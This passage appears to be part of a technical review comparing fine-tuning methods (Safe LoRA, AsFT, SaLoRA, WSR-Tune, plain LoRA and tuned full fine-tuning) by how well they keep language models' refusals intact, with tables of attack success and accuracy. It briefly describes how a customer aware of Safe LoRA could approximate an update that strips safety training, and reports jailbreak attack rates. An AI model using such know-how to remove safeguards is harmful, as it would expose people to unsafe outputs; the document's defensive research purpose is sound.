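Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-7b-Chat (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) to tell harmful requests paired with refusals from harmless exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifiers were more than 10% less accurate, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented harmful requests.

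Harmless data can cause this because a matrix's gradient depends on the inputs it receives during training. If harmless prompts also activate the part of a matrix that supports refusals, the gradient will generally change that part too. Li and colleagues assume this overlap, citing Wei and colleagues' pruning experiments.

Their remedy is to stop the LoRA update from adding anything along the directions that refusals use. They run about 300 harmful prompts, paired with refusals, through the model and record each layer's outputs. The columns of a matrix U hold the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs. A fixed matrix then removes these directions from whatever the LoRA adapter (its two trainable matrices) produces:

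C = I − UUᵀ, and adapter output = CBAx.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. In the two-weight example, this corresponds to removing the part along u. The restriction applies to every input x, so no LoRA update in this layer can write directly to the 32 protected directions.

The fixed matrix also makes training harder. Li and colleagues found that SaLoRA learned less well than ordinary LoRA when it started from LoRA's usual values for A and B. They therefore compute starting values from a sample of the customer's data and adjust the original weights so that the model's behavior is unchanged when training starts.

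They trained four models on Alpaca and tested them on harmful requests from AdvBench not used to compute C. The table shows the share of unsafe answers with rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
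| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

The improvement also appeared on JailbreakBench, a different set of harmful requests, where Llama 2's rate was 37% with LoRA and 3% with SaLoRA. In a separate test of usefulness, Llama 2 averaged 62.9% on eight commonsense reasoning tasks with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA, so the gain in safety didn't come from failing to learn.

Mistral was safer after fine-tuning than before, and preserving its original features cannot explain that improvement. Li and colleagues suspect that training weakened other features, which made the safety features relatively stronger.

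All of this training data was harmless. The protection is also less complete than the formula suggests. C limits what each adapter adds, but adapters in earlier layers can change a later layer's input, which can change what that layer's original weights output along the protected directions. Some researchers argue that such orthogonality decays during training.

### Freezing weights in new coordinates

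WSR-Tune combines freezing weights with choosing the direction of updates. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that freezing fails because safety is spread across the usual weights, and that a different coordinate system could concentrate it.

In the two-weight example, the new coordinates could be 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ and 0.8w₁ − 0.6w₂. These contain the same information as the original weights, but only the first affects refusals. Freezing that coordinate has the same effect as removing the part of the update along u.

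For a real matrix W, Kim and colleagues collect the activations that enter it while the model processes harmful prompts with refusals. They store them as the columns of a matrix H and decompose

HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the refusal data activate them. In these coordinates, the weight matrix W becomes W̃ = WU, and multiplying by Uᵀ recovers W. The method then measures how steeply the loss on refusals changes with each entry of W̃, freezes the 10% of entries with the steepest gradients, and trains the rest.

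Each new coordinate mixes many original weights, so freezing 10% of the coordinates partly constrains 99.9% of the original weights, though nearly all of those weights can still change. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the preparation took about ten minutes and training took 39.

Kim and colleagues first compared ordinary freezing with WSR-Tune on a Llama-2-7B model that they had safety-trained themselves. The attack success rates are averages over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

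| Frozen during fine-tuning | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of ordinary weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of ordinary weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of ordinary weights | 18.4% |
| 10% in the new coordinates | 14.7% |

Freezing 10% in the new coordinates protected refusals better than freezing half of the ordinary weights. This comparison doesn't include task performance, but the main experiments do. For the next table, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on GSM8K or, for the Llama 3 models, on MATH, a set of competition problems.

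| Model | Attack success: full fine-tuning | WSR-Tune | Accuracy: full fine-tuning | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

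WSR-Tune improved safety on every model and lowered accuracy on only one. The safety gains were much larger for the two Llama 2 models than for the newer ones, because full fine-tuning did less harm to the newer models.

In another experiment, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, most of the protection came from choosing which weights to freeze rather than from the new coordinates. Applying the same selection rule to ordinary weights reduced attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. Using the new coordinates reduced attack success further, to 6.9%, but accuracy fell to 39.0%. That 2.3-point advantage isn't large, since an arbitrary change to how WSR-Tune represents a layer's outputs moved its attack success rate by up to 1.5 points.

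The amount frozen also made surprisingly little difference. Freezing 1% of the new coordinates gave 6.8% attack success, 10% gave 6.9% and 30% gave 8.1%. Safety might be concentrated in the top 1%, as the theory predicts. The change of coordinates might also explain the result, because AdamW, the optimizer Kim and colleagues used, scales each coordinate's adjustments separately, so changing coordinates alters training even when nothing is frozen. A run in the new coordinates without freezing would help separate these explanations, but their ablation doesn't include one.

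They also measured how selective the frozen directions are, using examples that were not used to choose them. These directions carried 53% of the activation energy on safety examples and 36% on math problems, compared with 32% and 29% for ordinary freezing. The new coordinates therefore separate safety from math better, but far from completely, and other researchers dispute that a distinct safety subspace exists.

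### Whether both pictures of safety can be right

Safe LoRA and AsFT keep updates along the alignment direction, while SaLoRA and WSR-Tune keep them away from directions that refusals depend on. If these were the same direction, each approach would keep the part of the update that the other removes. In the two-weight example, the first would keep (−1.2, −1.6) and the second would keep (−0.8, 0.6).

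The alignment direction, however, is a change in the weights from the base model to the chat model, whereas the directions in SaLoRA and WSR-Tune come from activations while the model handles harmful requests. Moving the weights further along the alignment direction may change how the model refuses without making it refuse less, because this resembles continuing the original safety training. Leaving unchanged the activations that produce refusals may also preserve refusals. Both approaches can therefore work, since each describes only some of the safe updates.

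SaLoRA is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim behind AsFT, that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction destroys safety. SaLoRA blocks only 32 output directions in each matrix and permits most perpendicular movement. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models stayed safe after moderate changes in random directions, which are nearly all perpendicular to the alignment direction. So only some perpendicular directions seem to be dangerous.

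Yang and colleagues' fallback for models without a published base version fits this reading. It estimates a harmful direction from harmful data and keeps updates perpendicular to it. On AGNEWS, this reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, with no loss of accuracy.

Movement along the alignment direction isn't always safe either. Subtracting V from the chat model's weights restores the base model, which has had no safety training. That update lies exactly along the alignment direction, so an exact projection would leave it unchanged and AsFT's penalty would be zero. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this update, but a customer who knew about the restriction could try to approximate the update deliberately. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may be able to get around it.

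Researchers have proposed other ways to choose the directions. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) selects the directions in which small weight changes affect the loss most, then checks that moving along them changes refusals. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) examines safety training done through LoRA and reports that the safety update occupies exactly as many directions as the LoRA rank, which LoRA's design largely guarantees. It also reports that changing the rank affected safety only slightly. This suggests that a few directions are enough to add refusals, but it doesn't establish that protecting a few directions is enough to keep them.

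### How the methods compare in the same test

Kim and colleagues tested all four approaches with LoRA. Their version, WSR-LoRA, builds its starting adapter from the largest components of the original matrix, expresses it in the new coordinates and freezes 30% of the entries in each of the adapter's two thin matrices. This protects safety less exactly than full WSR-Tune because the update is the product of the two matrices, so changing one also changes the effect of frozen entries in the other.

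Each cell in the table gives the average attack success rate, then task accuracy.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 25.9% / 36.2% | 21.6% / 48.6% | 5.8% / 25.3% | 12.9% / 70.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.3% / 31.1% | 3.6% / 42.3% | 3.9% / 22.0% | 4.9% / 69.3% |
| AsFT | 5.3% / 19.7% | 0.9% / 28.4% | 3.4% / 5.7% | 4.8% / 36.6% |
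| SaLoRA | 30.8% / 38.7% | 17.8% / 38.4% | 6.6% / 23.2% | 11.3% / 68.2% |
| WSR-LoRA | 7.4% / 33.5% | 3.0% / 44.8% | 4.2% / 24.0% | 5.2% / 70.8% |

AsFT was the safest method on all four models, but it lost so much accuracy that customers would have little reason to use it. One would expect this if its penalty mainly limits how much the model changes. SaLoRA was less safe than ordinary LoRA in nine of Kim and colleagues' eleven comparisons, while Safe LoRA and WSR-LoRA were each safer in ten. Safe LoRA lowered accuracy in seven of the eleven. WSR-LoRA raised it in seven and lowered it in four.

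These results conflict with the favorable ones in the AsFT and SaLoRA papers, but the tests differed. Kim and colleagues trained AsFT at six times the learning rate Yang and colleagues used, and kept λ at 1. Most of the attacks that succeeded against SaLoRA were jailbreaks, whereas the SaLoRA paper mainly measured responses to direct requests. Kim and colleagues were also comparing rival methods with their own. The disagreement still shows that a method's advantage can disappear when the task, the training settings or the attacks change.

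The comparison doesn't cover customers who intend harm, because Kim and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data. Developers reported results on harmful training examples for only two of the four methods, Safe LoRA and AsFT, and those examples were not designed to defeat the restriction.

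## The case for low-rank updates, and whether smaller updates do as well

Safe LoRA, AsFT and SaLoRA each add a safety restriction to LoRA, which already restricts fine-tuning to low-rank updates and which many customers use to save memory. If plain LoRA kept refusals intact, most providers would need nothing more. It might do so if training used the few available directions for the task and left the rest of the model's behavior, including its refusals, roughly as it was.

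Qi and colleagues' results already show that LoRA doesn't stop harmful examples from removing refusals. For harmless data the evidence is mixed, and much of the difficulty is separating the effect of a low rank from the effect of changing the weights less.

### The evidence that LoRA forgets less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) is the usual source for this claim. It trained Llama-2-7B on code or math, either by continued pretraining on raw text or by instruction tuning on questions with answers, and then tested abilities the model had before this training. A lower score in the table means the model forgot more.

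| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Math, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Math, instruction tuning | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

Full fine-tuning on code caused substantially more forgetting than LoRA at any rank. On math, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. LoRA's benefit therefore depends on the rank and the training data.

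LoRA can also forget less because it has learned less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which BERT, a small older language model, learned several tasks one after another. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 with LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned model finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the LoRA model must have learned less in the first place.

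Customers with modest datasets may not face that tradeoff, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns such datasets as well as full fine-tuning does. LoRA would be an easy choice if it also forgot less on them, but the finding is about learning and doesn't establish anything about refusals.

*SPQR* (2025) comes closer to the question, although it covers text-to-image models. After fine-tuning on harmless images and captions, the LoRA versions often resisted unsafe prompts at least as well as the fully fine-tuned versions. Raising the rank from 4 to 8 to 16 gave the models more capacity to adapt but also weakened their safety. The paper's explanation is that harmless data produces little pressure along the directions that matter for safety, and a small update has little capacity to disturb them by accident.

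Low-rank updates can still change how often a model refuses when the training data targets refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) studies the reverse task of adding refusals to models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Full fine-tuning made these models safer but worse at reasoning, while LoRA made them about as safe and largely preserved their reasoning, even at rank 1. This is good evidence that LoRA can preserve unrelated abilities. It also means that changing each matrix along one direction can greatly change how often a model refuses, so a low rank doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve refusals.

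### Forgetting and the learning rate

Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning usually pick one learning rate for each, often the one that learns the task best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that this choice produced the best-known result, the 2024 finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Its experiments showed the same pattern when they used only the best learning rate for each method. Across a range of learning rates, however, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

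This can happen because the learning rate can affect learning and forgetting differently. Suppose that halving the rate lowers a model's score on the new task by one point but prevents a ten-point drop on everything else. A researcher who selects only for the new task will choose the higher rate and conclude that full fine-tuning causes a lot of forgetting. A fair comparison would cover the whole range of trade-offs that each method offers.

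Safety studies often have the same problem. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* uses a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning caused too much forgetting at high rates and LoRA learned too slowly at low ones. Each rate may suit its method, but when rank and learning rate change together, we can't tell which was responsible for the result.

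### The safety basin

If a lower learning rate protects a model as well as LoRA does, the common cause may be that both keep the new weights close to the old ones. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far the weights of four models could move before refusals failed. They chose a random direction d, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and tested models with the weights

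θ + αd.

At α = 0.1, the change is a tenth as large as the weights. At each step, the altered model received 80 harmful requests from AdvBench.

The two Llama models, Mistral and Vicuna all kept refusing while α was small, then lost their refusals almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights a "safety basin". General ability, by contrast, declined gradually as α grew. The models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing, so the high attack success rates weren't just due to gibberish.

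On this view, fine-tuning is safe as long as it keeps the model inside the basin, and LoRA helps only if it keeps the update small. Lowering the learning rate, stopping early or scaling down the finished update should then work just as well.

However, fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. Yang and colleagues found the basin far narrower along a direction learned from harmful data than along the alignment direction, so a change of the same size can be harmless or disastrous depending on its direction. The basin's width in random directions may also predict little about fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues propose a measure as a guide to fine-tuning risk. It averages how far attack success stays below 100% as α varies between −0.5 and 0.5. By this measure, Llama 3 is more robust than Llama 2, but when Li and Kim fully fine-tuned both on Dolly, Llama 3 gave the worst kind of answer about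 twice as often. The system prompt may explain part of the discrepancy, because Peng and colleagues tested Llama 3 with Llama 2's system prompt, which generally made models safer.

### Full fine-tuning with better settings

The most direct evidence against a special role for LoRA comes from *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* by Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of WSR-Tune. They started from the settings Qi and colleagues had used and asked how much of the damage from harmless data was due to those settings.

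They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before changing the weights. Settings that trained the model more slowly got more passes, so that a low attack success rate wouldn't just mean the model had barely trained. The table compares the default run, the best full fine-tuning run and three other methods.

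| Method | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Score on harmless prompts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, default | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48 | 32.58 |
| Full fine-tuning, tuned | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76 | 37.22 |
| LoRA | 3.72% | 44.40% | 73.33 | 42.78 |
| Gradient clipping | 9.62% | 50.00% | 73.33 | 37.26 |
| Weight averaging | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00 | 49.35 |

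WildJailbreak contains prompts written to get around refusals, and TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy. Gradient clipping caps the gradients before each step.

On AdvBench, nearly all of LoRA's apparent safety advantage comes from comparing it with full fine-tuning at poor default settings. Compared with that default run, LoRA cuts attack success by about 12 points, and full fine-tuning with better settings cuts it by about 11. The remaining gap is about five requests out of 520, which could easily be chance.

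The tuned model scored 4.89 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 4.46 for the default run, which suggests that it wasn't safer simply because it had learned less. A difference of that size means little, though, because Kim and colleagues elsewhere report 3.88 for default training on Dolly with the same attack success rate.

The comparison has other gaps. Kim and colleagues don't report LoRA's rank or learning rate, so LoRA might also have improved with tuning. They chose the best settings from trials that measured attack success as well as utility, whereas a customer who tunes only for the task could choose less safe ones. The LoRA comparison also covers only Llama, and tuning left more damage in other models. It reduced attack success from 63.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% in Phi-3.

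Customers may have a reason to avoid the safer settings. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate usually gave better task accuracy, but on most tasks it did substantially more damage to safety. Even at the lower rate, Mistral, which answered 65.5% of one set of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, became substantially less safe. Kim and colleagues' result shows that better trade-offs exist, but a customer who looks only at task accuracy may not find them.

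### Whether distance explains the protection

Kim and colleagues think LoRA, lower learning rates and weight averaging all work by keeping the weights close to where they started. They tested this by adding random noise to every weight. At a standard deviation of 0.004, refusals had disappeared while utility was declining only slowly, much as the safety basin would predict. Among the fine-tuned models they compared, those whose weights had moved farther tended to answer more harmful requests.

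The second result is only a correlation. A high learning rate moves the weights farther, but it also changes which solution training reaches, so distance may just be a sign of aggressive training. Another experiment in the same paper isolates distance better by mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. An equal mix gives θ + ½Δθ, which halves the update without changing its direction. Attack success fell as the share of original weights rose, while utility stayed fairly steady. A provider could try this on any finished model with almost no extra compute.

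Two other results in the same work are hard to explain only by how far the weights moved. Kim and colleagues penalized large changes to the weights, which is the most direct way to keep an update small. The penalty reduced attack success only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly, and on Alpaca attack success stayed at 18.46%. MT-Bench scores fell on both datasets, so the penalty was strong enough to interfere with learning even though it did little to preserve refusals.

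Kim and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of harmless instructions. That is about as many examples as Dolly has. Attacks then succeeded 0.0% of the time, compared with 15.96% after training on Dolly, and utility was higher. They don't report how far the weights moved in each case, but a similar amount of training on different harmless data had very different effects.

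Fine-tuning on harmful data can remove refusals with a very small update if it points in the right direction. An optimizer such as AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the five updates in Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack would move a weight by only about 0.00025, a sixteenth of the noise level at which refusals disappeared in Kim and colleagues' test. Keeping updates small probably reduces accidental damage, but it doesn't replace checking what the model would learn from the data.

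It is also unclear why weight averaging did best. The method keeps a running average of the weights, updated after each step as

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights.

The benefit Kim and colleagues measured may be real, but the formula doesn't support their explanation that averaging helps hold on to the original model. With η = 0.25, which gave the best balance in their trials, the original weights' own share of the average falls below a thousandth after five steps. If training then continues from the average, each step is only a quarter shorter, and a 25% lower learning rate seems unlikely to account for so large a gain.

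### Tests in which LoRA did worse or rank mattered little

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, 2024) found the opposite of what we would expect from the case for LoRA. They studied LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its developers built it by fine-tuning the text-only model Vicuna on pictures and conversations. The table gives attack success on text requests, first for Vicuna and then for LLaVA models trained on the original or a cleaned dataset.

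| Size and test | Vicuna | Full | LoRA | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench | 3.3% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 7B, XSTest | 9.5% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 22.5% | 21.5% |
| 13B, AdvBench | 0.4% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 13B, XSTest | 5.5% | 10.0% | 14.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% |

With the original data, LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning in every row, and the models' helpfulness scores were close. An automatic classifier flagged 247 training samples as unsafe, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. After Zong and colleagues removed these samples and retrained, most of the difference between the methods disappeared. They suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few examples, and so picked up the harmful ones more easily. LoRA also usually uses a higher learning rate, which could produce the same pattern.

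This result matters for customers who believe their data is harmless. A few hundred bad examples are easy to miss in a large dataset, and LoRA may be the wrong choice if the data contains them. Cleaning the data didn't restore Vicuna's original safety under either method, so LoRA doesn't seem to have protected these models even after the identified harmful samples were removed.

The clearest figures on rank come from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a defense called PATCHER for open-weight models. Its tests used a safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems, so they don't represent a customer with clean data. The next table shows the attack success rate without PATCHER, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

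| Learning rate | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 67.5% | 73.9% | 79.9% |

Quadrupling the rank added 6 to 8 points, while raising the learning rate fivefold added about 65. LoRA appears to prevent the damage almost completely in the first row, but the second row shows only a modest benefit. Comparing methods at equal learning rates is unfair because LoRA generally needs a higher rate to learn as much.

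Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison. For the model protected by PATCHER, full fine-tuning at the lower learning rate gave 29.6% accuracy on math problems and an average attack success rate of 20.9%. LoRA at rank 128 reached only 20.0% accuracy at the same learning rate, with 10.3% attack success. At the higher learning rate, its accuracy rose to 23.0% and its attack success to 63.3%. LoRA at either learning rate therefore learned less than full fine-tuning at the lower one, and at the higher one it was also far less safe. However, PATCHER's training had simulated full fine-tuning attacks at the lower learning rate, which gives full fine-tuning an advantage.

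A higher learning rate didn't always improve performance. Without PATCHER, the higher rate lowered LoRA's math accuracy from 16.0% to 9.0% at rank 32 and from 16.0% to 10.4% at rank 128. For that model the lower rate was both safer and more accurate, so a customer tuning only for accuracy would have chosen the safer setting.

### Whether the measurements are reliable enough

The disputed differences are often only a few points, so errors in scoring refusals can account for them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, tested how much the conclusions depend on the measurement method. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. Four have answers that a program can check: math problems, science reasoning questions, multiple-choice science questions, and true-or-false questions about a passage. The fifth is Alpaca.

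For each model and dataset, they tried updates of rank 16 and 64, applied either to two attention matrices per layer or to all the linear layers. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 80 training runs and 400 saved models. They then gave these models 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections and also measured how coherent the answers were.

Some of the apparent harm was a scoring error. Models trained to reply with a single letter or word began to do so whatever the prompt. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a request for help hiding the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, marked the answer as unsafe. After training on the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but many of the answers counted as harmful were single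 letters. Such a model has lost its ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault but not the same as giving harmful answers.

This error could bias comparisons between methods. If full fine-tuning overfits a narrow answer format more than LoRA does, this kind of judge, like a search for refusal phrases, will count the difference as a loss of safety.

Whether fine-tuning appeared to improve or damage safety also depended on the test questions. After training on math problems, the larger Llama model was much less harmful than the original on one set of questions, SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

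Two reasonable definitions of safety also sometimes gave conflicting results. One judge checked whether the model complied with the request, and the other checked whether the answer was harmful. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe information. For the smallest Llama model, compliance rose over five passes through Alpaca while harmfulness fell.

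The PATCHER tests show how much the judge alone can change a result. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the average attack success rate after full fine-tuning was 51.1% without PATCHER and 20.9% with it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 21.6% and 16.9%. PATCHER lowered the rate under every judge tried, but the reduction shrank from about 30 points to about 5. A person checked a sample of answers and agreed with Qwen3-Max on only 42 of the 54 AdvBench answers it had marked as harmful.

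### Safe LoRA under a fairer test

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA, which projects some of a finished LoRA update onto the alignment direction, in their setup. For ordinary LoRA, they chose the settings and number of passes that gave the best task accuracy, as a customer would. The Safe LoRA results in the table were chosen by the same rule. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

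| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, math | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% |
| Llama 8B, math | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Qwen 4B, math | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Qwen 8B, math | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% |
| Llama 1B, science reasoning | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
| Llama 8B, science reasoning | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B, science reasoning | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
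| Qwen 8B, science reasoning | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

On math, Safe LoRA made all four models safer and the two Qwen models more accurate as well. On science reasoning, it left the larger Llama and Qwen models less accurate and more harmful. Across the 16 combinations of model and checkable task, Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers in 11 and accuracy in 11. Some of the largest safety gains were on the multiple-choice task, where incoherent answers had inflated the harmfulness of ordinary LoRA.

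Selecting for safety instead improves refusals but lowers task accuracy. After math training, the safest Safe LoRA version of the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of the questions, but it missed most of the accuracy gain that ordinary LoRA achieved. Its accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 68.5% for ordinary LoRA and 45.9% before any fine-tuning.

There was often little damage to prevent. Ordinary LoRA on math raised harmful answers by about two points in each Llama model, barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one much safer. Hsu and colleagues' large gains came from cases in which ordinary LoRA did severe damage, so both sets of results can be right. Such a method may offer little to a customer whose model would have stayed safe without it.

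Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, and they kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. Their results are therefore more useful for deciding how to compare methods than for judging whether LoRA protects refusals.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

The closest template for a decisive experiment is *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, in which Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training classifiers to recognize unsafe prompts. They trained small, 400-million-weight models with up to 15 random seeds per condition. Full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate at learning rates fixed in advance. The gap closed when they chose both methods' learning rates by the same search, which they did for one of their two model types. Because they had decided beforehand how small a difference would count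 as equivalence, they could conclude that the methods matched, not just that they had found no gap.

These classifiers don't answer requests, so the result doesn't transfer directly to refusals, but the same experimental design would work. A test for refusals would use several model families and harmless datasets with checkable answers, screened for stray harmful examples. Full fine-tuning and LoRA at each of several ranks would get an equal search over learning rates and training lengths. The search also has to adjust for the constant that multiplies LoRA's update, because under the usual scaling a higher rank shrinks the adapter's gradients, as Alderete and colleagues point out. Researchers would then compare attack success among models with the same task accuracy.

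That would show whether LoRA offers a better trade-off, but not why. To separate rank from distance, researchers could take a fully fine-tuned update, keep only the eight largest directions in each matrix, and rescale it to its original length. They could also shrink the complete update to the length of a LoRA update that performs equally well on the task. If low rank itself protects refusals, the first change should make the model safer. If distance explains the protection, the first change should have little effect and the second should match LoRA's safety. Each altered model would need a new accuracy test, because a gain in safety would not support either explanation if the model could no longer do the task. The shrunken update could also serve as the size control missing from the Safe LoRA and AsFT experiments.

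The test would also need about 2,000 harmful requests per model to measure the difference between two models to within one percentage point when attack success is near 4%, even before allowing for variation between training runs. AdvBench has only 520. The requests should come from several collections, and at least two judges should score the answers after a separate check has removed incoherent ones. If LoRA and well-tuned full fine-tuning still did equally well, a provider could choose between them on cost and rely on the learning rate for protection.

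## The case that safety cannot be separated from other abilities

Freezing weights and confining updates can work well only if the part of a model that produces refusals is distinct enough to protect while the rest keeps learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that it isn't. In their experiments on five Llama and Qwen models, the weight directions that safety training had changed most were also good directions for learning math and for learning to give harmful answers. If that holds generally, a provider who blocks those directions to preserve refusals also blocks some of the learning the customer wants.

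### Building a candidate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues start from the same weight difference that Safe LoRA uses, W_chat − W_base. They apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix of this difference, which gives perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The top k directions span the candidate safety subspace. They then use a projection to split any later fine-tuning update into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it.

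The researchers fine-tune the chat model as usual, replace the finished update with one of these parts, and test the result. If the subspace is specific to safety, the effects of harmful training should depend on the part inside it much more than the effects of math training do.

The chat model's weight difference reflects much more than refusals, so they built a second candidate by training base models only on answers labeled safe in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and taking the resulting weight difference.

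Projection also makes an update smaller, which weakens all of its effects. To separate this from the choice of directions, Ponkshe and colleagues ran two controls, one using k directions picked at random from the alignment update's full list and the other using k directions from a matrix of random numbers. They also measured the share of the update's squared length, or energy, that each projection kept. This share rose in proportion to the number of directions for both math and harmful training, whether the directions were top or random. Any difference in behavior between top and random directions therefore comes from the directions themselves.

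### Keeping the top directions

The useful training used 20,000 math problems, with accuracy measured on GSM8K. The harmful training used 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and GPT-4o-mini scored the model's replies to AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table compares the full update with versions that keep a quarter of the directions, using the random-matrix control.

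| Model | Math accuracy, before → after | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
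| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The top directions made harmful training more effective in all five models and math training more effective in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changing the weights along these directions has large effects, whatever the training data.

The paper describes the amplification as equal, which fits the two smallest models better than the others. In Llama-2 7B, a random quarter of the harmful update had 10% of its full effect and the top quarter had 36%. For math, the figures were 30% and 40%. Choosing the top quarter therefore seems to amplify harmful learning more than math learning, although a one-point difference in math accuracy is within the sampling error of GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test questions.

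Either way, the result counts against the assumption behind Safe LoRA and AsFT that updates along the alignment directions are safe. The harmful updates that stayed inside the alignment subspace did more damage than random updates of about the same size.

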